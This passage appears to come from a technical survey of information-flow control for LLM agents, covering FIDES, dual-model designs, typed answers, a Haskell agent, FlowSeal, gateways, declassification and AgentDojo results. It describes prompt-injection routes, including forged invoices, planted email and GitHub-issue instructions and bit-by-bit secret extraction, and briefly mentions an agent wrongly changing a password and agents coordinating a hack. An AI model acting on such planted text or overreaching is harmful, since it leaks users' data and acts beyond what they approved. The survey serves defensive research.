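Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first, trusted action, covers calls with consequences, such as payments. It allows a call with arguments a₁ to aₙ only if

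label(call) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = trusted

The second, permitted flow, covers calls that send data to other people. It allows a call only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data:

readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for software developers, illustrates the second policy with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent reads both emails, its reply has the label

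{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it. No attacker is involved, since Marco is only curious.

Each policy alone prevents only some harms. Under permitted flow, an injection can't make the agent show data to people who may not read it, but it can still make the agent delete files or send messages. Under trusted action, an injection can't trigger a leak, but the agent can still share confidential data when the user asks for it. Researchers call this protection against injected leaks robust declassification, because untrusted data can't influence the decision to lift a secrecy label. Using both policies gives the strongest protection but blocks the most work.

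In their tests, Costa and colleagues chose different combinations for different tools:

| Tool | What FIDES required |
|---|---|
| Send an email or message, or create a calendar event | Permitted flow or a trusted call |
| Make a payment, change a password, delete a file or book a hotel | A trusted call |
| Add people to an existing event | Both |

They also made the permitted-flow policy block messages with untrusted links, since following a link can send data to an attacker. But they weakened the trusted-action policy by checking only the call's label and ignoring its arguments. The planner can then make a payment with an account number that the quarantined model took from a forged invoice. The original policy would stop that payment, but it would also stop payments for genuine invoices unless somebody endorsed the details.

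Microsoft has added experimental support for labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, and to its Agent Framework, which also supports the dual-model pattern. Microsoft describes an attack in which someone posts a request in a public software project, and an agent responds by copying material from a private project into a public comment. Microsoft's policy prevents the agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private. An agent that uses only public or only private projects can work without interruption.

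### Three tasks with the same emails

Costa and colleagues compare several designs on three requests. They informally count a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The emails are untrusted, and the user's request is trusted.

| Design | Forward three emails to a colleague | Summarise three emails and send the summary | Create a meeting if an email asks for one |
|---|---|---|---|
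| Simple agent | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Variables only | Safe | Unsafe, because the planner must read the emails | Unsafe, for the same reason |
| Variables and a quarantined model | Safe | Safe | Unsafe, for the same reason |
| FIDES with typed answers | Safe | Safe | Safe under a looser rule |

The simple agent is unsafe for all three because it reads the emails before it acts. With variables, the planner can forward them in two calls:

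```
read_emails(number = 3)
send_message(to = user, message = #read_emails_0)
```

The planner could have written both calls before any email arrived, so nothing in the emails can affect its choice.

For the summary, some model has to read the text. If the planner inspects the emails, its next call is unsafe. If it asks the quarantined model, it can still send the result without reading it:

```
read_emails(number = 3)
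query_llm(prompt = "Summarise ...", input = #read_emails_0)
send_message(to = user, message = #query_llm_0)
```

The third request can't have a fixed plan, because the agent has to create an event if an email contains a meeting request and stop if none does. The quarantined model can work out which case applies, but its answer goes into a variable that the planner can't read. To choose the next step, the planner therefore needs some information from an untrusted email.

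Costa and colleagues turn this difference into a definition. Let D be the set of all data that the agent's tools might find, and let plans(d) be the set of plans that complete the task when the data is *d*. A plan is a sequence of tool calls followed by a final response, and it may refer to variables by name. A task is data independent if at least one plan works whatever the data is:

⋂ plans(d) over all d in D ≠ ∅

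A task is data dependent if no single plan is correct for all the data the agent might read. Forwarding and summarising are data independent. Handling a meeting request is data dependent, because a correct plan must create an event if the inbox contains a request and must not create one if it doesn't.

The tools also affect whether a task is data dependent. If a shop accepts a whole shopping list in one call, an agent can buy the ingredients for any recipe with the same plan. If it accepts only one product per call, the number of calls depends on the recipe, so the task becomes data dependent. A shopping tool that accepts whole lists could therefore make an agent more useful without weakening its policy.

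AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, and the researchers' classification implies that 77 are data independent. Variables are enough for 26 of these, and the other 51 also need the quarantined model. The remaining 20 are data dependent, and 16 of them involve banking or Slack.

### Answers that carry only a few bits

The FIDES planner has the quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request and restricts the answer to a Boolean (true or false). The planner inspects only that answer. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

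Software can enforce the answer's type with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. An injection may take over the quarantined model completely and change its answer from false to true, but it can't make the model pass a new instruction to the planner.

FIDES can also include the type in the label. The types form a lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry:

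Boolean ≤ a choice from a fixed list ≤ text

An untrusted Boolean is labeled (untrusted, Boolean), so a policy can accept it where it would refuse data labeled (untrusted, text). This is a form of endorsement that limits how much influence the untrusted data can have. Strictly speaking, it breaks the rule that calls must depend only on trusted inputs, but Costa and colleagues accept this because a single Boolean is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

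A Boolean passes at most one bit, and a choice from *n* options passes at most log₂ *n* bits. *k* Booleans can have 2ᵏ combinations of values, so ten can select among 1,024 plans if the planner responds differently to each combination. The label doesn't record how many answers the planner has seen, because the join of two Boolean types is still Boolean. A designer who wants to limit the total information passed has to count the answers separately.

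A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so 14 well-chosen answers are enough to identify one. An attacker may find this hard to arrange because the planner writes the questions, but a policy that allows unlimited confidential Booleans doesn't rule it out.

The damage one bit can do depends on how the planner uses it. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to book a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The planner reads only the answer "true" and makes the booking. False reviews might trigger the booking, but they can't change the hotel or the dates, which came from the user. If the agent were instead asked to make a large payment once a supplier had delivered an order, one false bit would be enough to steal the money.

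The details that follow a Boolean can be untrusted too. An attacker who gets the agent to create a meeting also writes the date and the list of participants. A policy that checked only the Boolean would miss this, so FIDES has to check the arguments separately. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so those tests give little evidence of how well typed answers work.

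### Letting the model that reads also act

A quarantined model without tools is safe but limited. If it finds a link to the page with the answer, it can't open the link. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a model that reads untrusted data keep its tools, but uses labels to restrict what the model does with them.

Their agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language with unusually strict types. A type describes a kind of value, such as a date or a number, and in Haskell it also records whether a program can do things like read files or use the network. The agent writes a complete new program each time it acts, so a compiler can check the program before it runs.

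In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The programmer defines a type called Trusted. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create values of this type, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only these values. The agent can sort and filter the entries freely, but the compiler rejects any program that tries to write an entry the agent made up. The model then gets the error message and tries again.

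Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 requests for bibliographies. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while their agent made no such errors in 925 citations. On AgentDojo, their system needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and in 0.26 percent of runs the model never produced a program that compiled.

The labels come from LIO, an existing Haskell library that gives every computation a floating label and checks it while the program runs. The compiler makes sure the agent's program can act only through LIO's functions.

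One of these functions, toLabeled, runs part of a program separately. Suppose an agent has to send a colleague a message based on what it finds on several websites:

1. The main agent starts a subagent inside toLabeled.
2. The subagent reads a website, and its own label becomes untrusted.
3. It can still call tools, but LIO checks each call against its new label.
4. It returns a message, which LIO wraps in the subagent's label.
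5. The main agent, whose label hasn't changed, passes the wrapped message to the sending tool without opening it.
6. The sending tool checks the recipient and the message's label.

The dual-model pattern is a special case of this where the subagent has no tools. In the version for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a subagent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the data it reads, as in the low-water mark policies of Biba and LOMAC. A colleague who plants an instruction in a message therefore gains little, because the subagent that reads it can't use privileges he lacks. When Zhou and colleagues made their subagents obey every planted instruction, the label checks still stopped all the attacks.

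They contrast their design with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that writes its whole program before it reads any data. This prevents planted text from changing the program, but the agent also can't write new steps in response to what it reads. Their own agent can read a search result and then write the next program, but this requires extra calls to the model.

Their guarantee covers any property that the host language enforces for every program that type-checks. Haskell has a few functions that bypass its type system, so the agent's programs have to use a restricted version, Safe Haskell. The programmer also has to express the right policy. If another function could turn ordinary text into a Trusted entry, the compiler would accept invented citations.

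Splitting an agent into subagents can also reduce the loss of usefulness when sensitive tools are reserved for particular subagents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found this by analysing, without running a language model, how the number and arrangement of agents affect what labels block.

### Requests that look like ordinary work

An attacker can also get private data by asking for it in a way that doesn't look like a request. In one scenario from Shim and colleagues, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily shares a document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in. In another attack, she emails the agent asking it to reply only with "completed", while a shared page contains an instruction to write down the details of Mark's case.

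The researchers tested these attacks on an agent instructed to get consent before answering any request for information. The blank section exposed 52 percent of the sensitive items, and the split request exposed 44 percent. The agent often didn't recognise that its strict instructions applied.

The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, moves this decision out of the agent's context. Each private record has a label listing its owner and the people allowed to receive it. A program intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read. It lets the agent write to people the owner trusts but not to people the owner has barred. For everyone else, it sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED. That model doesn't see the conversation, so nothing Emily says there can persuade it that she is asking for ordinary help.

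FlowSeal reduced leakage from the two attacks to 0.5 and 2.2 percent. Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can't reach an unauthorised person unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. This makes the checker central to the system, and they measured what happened without it:

| Checker's behaviour | Items leaked through the shared document | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the text with the records | 0.5% | 72.4% |
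| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When the checker always answered BLOCKED, no harmless tasks succeeded, because every recipient was unknown and the data's owners ignored requests for permission. Labels determined which messages needed checking, but a fallible language model made almost all the useful decisions. FlowSeal was also cautious about authorised sharing. When the owner was willing to consent, its agent shared 33 percent of the requested items, compared with 61 to 86 percent for the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often.

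FIDES checks each call against its policies in ordinary code. Shim and colleagues wrongly claim that it relies on its language model to enforce those policies, and conclude that it would be vulnerable to their attacks. They didn't test FIDES, and their threat model excludes prompt injection, the main problem FIDES addresses.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if FIDES enforces its policies perfectly, it guarantees only explicit secrecy, so which tools the agent calls may reveal confidential information to an observer. For example, if an agent posts a public project update every Friday unless a confidential email reports a delay, a missing update reveals the delay.

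Planted text can also change what the user reads without changing what the agent does. An attacker can use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary or, as in one of AgentDojo's attacks, instruct a travel assistant to praise a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't count these as successful injections, because they neither alter the agent's plan nor leak confidential data. The resulting text keeps its untrusted label, so the agent's software can mark it as untrusted on the screen. Also requiring a tool call's arguments to be trusted would stop the agent from sending a false summary to a colleague, but it would block accurate summaries of untrusted emails too.

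Wrong labels make every later check unreliable. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They also mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy. Microsoft and GitHub label everything in a private software project as trusted, including text that an employee pasted there from a website.

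Someone also has to describe what each tool does. To add a set of tools to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer specifies the format of each tool's results, writes a function that computes their labels, and chooses or writes a policy. Some systems replace simple labels with more detailed records of where data came from. These records allow more precise rules, but *SPA* (2026) points out that the systems' guarantee then depends on every handwritten tool policy being correct and complete.

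A correct label doesn't protect an agent if an attacker has taken over a trusted source. FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. If an attacker breaks into a colleague's email account, the mail server still authenticates the address. Willison warned of a simpler attack, in which someone tricks the user into copying malicious text into her own request and the planner treats it as part of her instructions.

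The model can also make a mistake when all the data it reads is trustworthy. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. A FIDES planner saw the trusted dates and amounts, while the untrusted descriptions stayed in variables. It decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted data had influenced the call. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model could mistakenly do anything the agent is able to do at a user's request. Models can also overreach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026.

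## How many tasks do agents lose when flow rules are enforced?

Researchers measure how much usefulness an agent loses under flow rules by giving it harmless tasks and comparing how many it finishes with and without the rules. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES this way on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test RTBAS.

### AgentDojo and its labels

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files (called workspace), a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. To test security, they paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. They assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The benchmark's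 built-in functions then checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had completed the attacker's. The researchers averaged their results over five runs.

AgentDojo has no labels, so "Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control" adds its own. It marks a field as untrusted if any injection task targets that field. If one attack uses the body of an email, for example, all email bodies are untrusted. This gives a clear baseline but probably makes FIDES look better than it would in practice. The labels cover every attack in the benchmark, whereas a designer can't know in advance where attackers will write. Fields that no attack targets also stay visible to the planner, which gives it more information than cautious labels would.

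The researchers also tuned the planner's instructions on the workspace tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, then reused them for the other settings and models. The workspace scores may therefore be slightly inflated.

### Results with GPT-4o

The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o without any attacks. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four settings, calculated from the published scores.

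| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Simple agent, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The rules halved the simple agent's mean score. In Slack it completed a fifth of the tasks, because reading almost anything there made its context untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, so it could still use more tools than the simple agent, and it did better in three settings.

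Travel was the exception. Many travel tasks need only tools that the rules allow in an untrusted context if no confidential data leaks, and none leaked. The simple agent therefore lost nothing, and its small gain is within the variation between runs. FIDES had to handle variables that it didn't need for security, and GPT-4o often handled them badly.

The rules stopped the attacks. Without them, the simple agent carried out 152 attacks, not counting cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. One test counts an attack as successful when the agent tries to invite someone to Slack, even if the policy blocks the invitation. Slack has 105 combinations of user task and injection, and the agent carried out 60 of those attacks, or 57 percent, so Costa and colleagues overstate the result when they write that almost all attacks succeeded against this agent.

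Without flow rules, FIDES carried out 21 attacks because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting untrusted text and then using its tools. Another defence, in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts, let through 20. With the rules on, none of the agents carried out an attack that broke the policy.

Attacks also disrupt an undefended agent's work for the user. The simple agent's mean score without rules fell from 84.3 to 72.0 percent under attack, while FIDES with rules stayed at about 50 percent. The gap between the two therefore narrowed from about 34 percentage points to about 22.

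### Variables or rules?

The loss of 34 points has two parts. Switching from the simple agent to FIDES without rules lowers the mean by

84.3 − 60.6 = 23.7 points

and switching on the rules lowers it by another

60.6 − 50.0 = 10.6 points

With GPT-4o, about 24 points of the loss came from working with variables and about 11 from the rules. These figures use unweighted means. Counting every task equally, which gives more weight to workspace (40 of the 97 tasks), reduces them to about 21 and 9.

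The split also depends on which change comes first. Adding rules to the simple agent lowers its score by 42 points, and adding variables then raises it by 8, although variables make an agent without rules worse.

The introduction to the FIDES paper reports a much smaller loss. It states that hiding data lowers task completion by 6.3 percent when policy checks are disabled, but doesn't name the model. Later, the paper gives the same figure for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The corresponding gap for GPT-4o is 23.7 points. The choice of average explains almost none of the difference, since the unweighted mean gap for o1 is 6.4 points.

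| Mean over the four settings | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no rules | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with rules | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Points lost to variables | 23.7 | 6.4 |
| Points lost to rules | 10.6 | 16.8 |
| Total points lost | 34.3 | 23.2 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o1, the better model, reduced the total loss by about a third. It eliminated most of the loss from variables, but o1 lost more tasks to the rules than GPT-4o did. A likely reason is that o1 could finish more tasks without the rules, including some that the rules then blocked. Even with o1, FIDES finished only 72 percent as many tasks as the simple agent without rules, though Costa and colleagues conclude that its loss in utility is modest compared with unprotected systems.

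### What a better model can recover

The AgentDojo tests left out the yes-or-no answers that help FIDES with data-dependent tasks, where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. Under the rules in these tests, a perfect model should be able to complete all the data-independent tasks, which gives a rough ceiling for each setting:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
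| Data-dependent tasks | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| Rough ceiling with rules | 95% | 90% | 56% | 57% |
| FIDES with rules, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES with rules, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

In banking, o1 had reached the ceiling, and in Slack it was within three points. A better model would gain little in these settings unless the rules, tools or labels changed. o1 was 30 points below the ceiling in workspace and 22 points below in travel, so better models could recover most of the remaining loss there.

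The failures that Costa and colleagues examined by hand fit this pattern. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as intended. Other failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent listed all the channels anyway, which needlessly made its context untrusted. In other tasks, it confused variable names.

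The ceiling is approximate, because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the information it should need. The researchers also tested an agent that had variables but no way to read them. By their classification, it should have completed no travel tasks, but with GPT-4o and no rules it completed 43 percent. Sometimes it guessed, for example by recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and chose the only payment dated 1 January. An agent can also pass some AgentDojo tasks by doing nothing, because that is the correct response.

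With o1, the same agent completed 2 percent of travel tasks and 18 percent on average, close to the 21 percent expected from the classification. According to the paper's text, this agent does well with o1, but the paper's tables contradict this. GPT-4o may have made lucky guesses with FIDES too, in which case o1's real improvement over GPT-4o is larger than the scores show.

Hiding the text of messages also doesn't hide how many there are. In one Slack task, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The agent fetched each channel's messages and saw only variable names, but it could count them. One channel returned an empty list, so the agent added Alice there. It completed the task without reading a message, and the policy allowed this. But anyone who could post in that channel could have changed the result by posting a few messages, even though the agent's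 context still counted as trusted.

### Newer models and old attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They compared their Haskell agent with CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any data. In the versions without rules, both systems kept their basic design but didn't check information flows. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 21, with one attempt at each and no attacks:

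| Model | Haskell agent, no rules | Haskell agent, with rules | CaMeL, no rules | CaMeL, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With the four models combined, the rules reduced the Haskell agent's score from 76 to 44 percent and CaMeL's from 73 to 24 percent. Letting the agent write new steps after reading data seems to recover a good part of what CaMeL loses. But with only 21 tasks, the results for individual models are uncertain. For one model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Haskell agent's advantage over CaMeL with the rules enforced ran from −7 to +34 points.

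The Haskell agent's best score with rules was 10 out of 21 (47.6 percent). FIDES scored the same in Slack with GPT-4o, a much older model, and 54.3 percent with o1. The two systems use different rules, so these scores don't show which is better, but they fit the estimate that the rules limit performance on these tasks more than the model does.

AgentDojo's attacks, however, no longer reveal much about these models. All four resisted all 105 attacks in each of three formats, with both systems, even without flow rules. On this test alone, flow rules would appear to make agents lose about a third of their tasks without preventing any attacks.

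Real attackers can adapt. Zhou and colleagues mention GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. They simulated a successful attack by giving any subagent that read a planted instruction only the attacker's text, without the user's task. Over seven runs without flow rules, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded with GPT 5.4 and 42 percent with Opus 4.7, with the other two models in between, while no attacks succeeded with the rules in place. The agents completed 67 to 76 percent of the users' tasks without the rules and 40 to 48 percent with them.

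*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. PIGuard, which filters out suspected injections, reduced this to zero, but the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time against it. The filter also lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. This loss of 35 points is about the same as the loss from FIDES with GPT-4o, but PIGuard provides no security guarantee.

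The same tests suggest why some tasks lost to flow rules are hard to recover safely. In banking, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user had left the choice of action open and 13.9 percent when the user had specified everything. An instruction to pay whatever a file says gives the file's author a lot of control, which is why attackers find such tasks useful and flow rules block them.

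AgentDojo can therefore still measure how much harmless work a defence blocks, if someone checks for guesses and scoring errors, but it's a poor test of whether a defence is needed.

### Checking more of each call

The FIDES policies in these tests did not check the labels of a call's arguments. *SPA* gives some idea of how many tasks agents lose under a stricter check. Its agent plans first and must also keep untrusted data out of arguments that need to be trusted. On AgentDojo, flow rules lowered its completion rate from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. Most of the loss came from plans that the checker rejected, often because they would have put the output of an untrusted tool into a protected argument.

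Four attacks succeeded without the rules, all in banking, and none succeeded in 949 runs with them. The agent lost 24 points under the rules, more than twice what FIDES lost with GPT-4o. But this agent was already weak without rules, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much a stronger one would lose to argument checks.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a smaller loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. The system mainly controls permissions and how agents pass them on, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of label tracking. In a separate test, the researchers treated Claude Haiku 4.5 as fully compromised. They observed no data theft, but 18 attacks succeeded that had other effects or used gaps in the policy.

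Agents lose some tasks because labels accumulate. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that reading more data can't fix a call that fails because the agent's label is too restrictive, since reading can only make the label stricter. Their system calculates how a call would change the label before running it. If the call would make the label too strict, the agent can do the reading in a temporary copy of itself, which returns only an answer from a fixed set.

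Kravchenko and colleagues report completion rates of 64.2 to 91 percent, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected episodes. They used a benchmark other than AgentDojo and simulated company workflows, so these scores can't be compared with AgentDojo scores.

Enforcement is likely to disrupt longer tasks more. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* simulated tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, divided among five agents. One call in each task introduced sensitive data, and every agent kept the labels of whatever it received. The paper measured loss as the share of calls made with a sensitive label, assuming that a policy might block them.

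As tasks grew longer, poorly connected groups of agents fell further behind groups whose agents could send data directly to whoever needed it. Data also labeled any intermediate agents it passed through. In 20-call tasks with four sensitive calls, routing everything through one coordinator added about 5 points to the loss. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal arrangement didn't eliminate the loss. The simulation didn't include a language model, so its results can't be used to predict how many real tasks would fail.

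### Gateways for existing agents

FIDES, CaMeL and the Haskell agent all require developers to change how an agent works. Two student theses from 2026 instead put a gateway between the agent and its tools. Both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so the gateway can inspect every call without changing the planner.

*PrISM* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, tracks whether untrusted data has entered the agent's work. It adds a separate detector for malicious tool descriptions, which taint tracking alone might treat as trusted. It reduced the worst-case attack success rate on InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, from 67.75 to 0.13 percent. According to the abstract, this came "at the expense of autonomous utility", so the lower attack rate is little evidence that the agent remained useful.

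*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown, describes SAMOS, which labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. A developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of the places each tool reads from and writes to as high or low. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

Ntousakis tried SAMOS on an attack like the one Microsoft described, in which an issue in a public GitHub project contains instructions for an agent to copy private information into a public file. After the agent reads the public issues, the gateway marks the session as public and blocks the agent from opening a private project. This stops the leak, but it's stricter than necessary. Under the usual confidentiality rule, the agent could read the private project and would only be stopped from writing to the public one. SAMOS would also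 stop a developer from having the agent read private code to understand a publicly reported bug.

Assigning labels to tools also fails when one tool can read both public and private projects. The developer must either change the tool so that its results include a label or split it into two tools and rely on the planner to choose the right one. Ntousakis claims that SAMOS preserves the original functionality, but the only evidence is this one case, without completion rates or speed measurements.

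### Time and tokens

Ordinary code can join and compare labels in far less time than a language model call takes. Most of the overhead comes from extra model calls, as with RTBAS, which roughly doubled the time and cost of a banking task.

FIDES needs an extra call whenever the planner asks the quarantined model a question. Costa and colleagues let the planner ask only one question and run only one tool at a time. They suggest that grouping questions and running tools in parallel would make FIDES faster, but they didn't measure its speed or token use.

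The Haskell agent took about three times as long as CaMeL on the Slack tasks. Most of the added time came from the extra model calls it makes after reading data. Correcting programs that failed the type check took only 3.4 percent of its time.

Tighter control can also save tokens. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 for both agents in the bibliography test. The ordinary agent made about four times as many model calls as the Haskell agent, read about 65 times as many tokens, and wrote 2.5 times as many. The Haskell agent could sort and filter entries with a program, so the model didn't have to read them all.

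Defences without flow labels have similar overheads. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a defence that plans in isolation to protect the agent from malicious tool descriptions. On AgentDojo, the defended agent used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended one when there was no attack, and 1.39 times as many under attack.

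## Who may lift a label, and how often must a person be asked?

In most of the completion rates so far, a call that breaks a policy counts as a failure. A real system can ask a person to lift the restriction instead, and every usable system has to lift some. A login program that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one. A shop releases a software key to a customer who has paid. Sabelfeld and Sands observe in *Declassification* that some systems would have no practical use if they could never leak a secret. Multilevel systems left such releases to trusted programs, whose output the flow rules didn't restrict.

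### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for releasing secrets by four questions:

| Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| What may the system release? | The average salary, but no individual salary |
| Who may release it? | Only the data's owner |
| Where in the system may the release happen? | Only in one trusted program |
| When may it happen? | After the customer's payment has arrived |

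The owner labels of Myers and Liskov answer "who", and the trusted downgrader in Rushby's definition answers "where". Neither limits what comes out.

A rule about "what" can be as exact as noninterference, which rejects any program that publishes the total wage bill. A weaker definition compares only memories that start with the same total:

if m₁ =ᴸ m₂ and total(m₁) = total(m₂), then c(m₁) =ᴸ c(m₂)

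A program that publishes the total now passes. One that publishes the boss's salary still fails, because the boss could earn 1,000 more and a clerk 1,000 less without changing the total. A program that first sets everyone else's salary to zero and then publishes the sum also fails, since the definition uses the salaries from before the program started. A checker that only looked for the approved calculation in the code would wrongly accept this last program.

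Answering one question can leave another unanswered. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a policy lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can ask for different digits each time can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Robust declassification, which FIDES uses to stop injected leaks, closes gaps of this kind. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a one-line program in which *z* is secret and *y* is public:

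```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy another secret into *z* controls what it releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can do neither. An attacker then learns no more by interfering with the program than by only watching it, so a reviewer can judge the releases by examining how the program behaves when nobody attacks.

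A robust program can still release information unwisely. For example, a program that publishes every salary on the first of the month is robust as long as nobody can tamper with it.

Microsoft provides a sample policy of this type for an agent that posts messages in a Teams channel. The policy engine goes through three rules in order:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, allow it if every member of the channel may already read the content.
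3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.

A planted instruction makes the context untrusted, so the first rule blocks it. But in a trusted context the agent may send confidential content to anyone, so the policy depends on the agent having understood its user.

Strict robustness would rule out the login program, because anyone can type a guess and the guess affects what the program reveals about the password. Myers and colleagues therefore let a program endorse untrusted data, which may then influence what the program releases. They call this weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

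Attackers then have reason to target endorsement. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a matching rule, robust endorsement, under which untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. A person who reads a stranger's email and then decides whether to trust it breaks this rule, because the stranger can try to persuade her through the email.

### Planning around the labels

The planner in FIDES has no information about which policies apply to its tools, so it may open an email it could have passed on unread, and then no longer be allowed to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a Microsoft agent built on FIDES and designed to avoid this.

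PRUDENTIA's planner tracks its context's label, and each tool's description includes that tool's policy. Before the planner opens a variable, it must call a planning tool, give the reason it can't pass the variable on unread or query the quarantined model instead, and list the calls it expects to make next. The planning tool only acknowledges this note, because the step is meant to make the planner reason before it reads the variable.

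The planner can then open the variable in one of two ways:

- It can ask the user to endorse the contents. If she agrees, the system relabels them as trusted, and the context stays trusted.
- It can open the variable without asking. The context then becomes untrusted for good, and the user has to approve every later call that requires a trusted context.

The model chooses between them, but ordinary code checks each call, as in FIDES, so an injection can't make the agent skip a request for approval.

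Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify a document once for all later calls. They chose to ask the user about each message instead, because whether it is appropriate to share private information depends heavily on the situation.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Suppose a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list of ten items in an email. Each item needs one call to a protected tool, meaning one that requires a trusted context. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If she endorses the email, she answers one request and the agent does the rest alone. The better choice depends on how many protected calls follow:

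| Protected calls after reading | Requests without endorsement | Requests with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

Under PRUDENTIA's instructions, the planner should ask for endorsement only if it expects to make more than one protected call. In one test, the user wanted a summary of her appointments and the link to reset a password. The agent only had to display the answer, so it opened the untrusted text without endorsement and finished without asking the user to approve anything. The link still came from an untrusted email, so a real user would have to decide whether to trust it before clicking.

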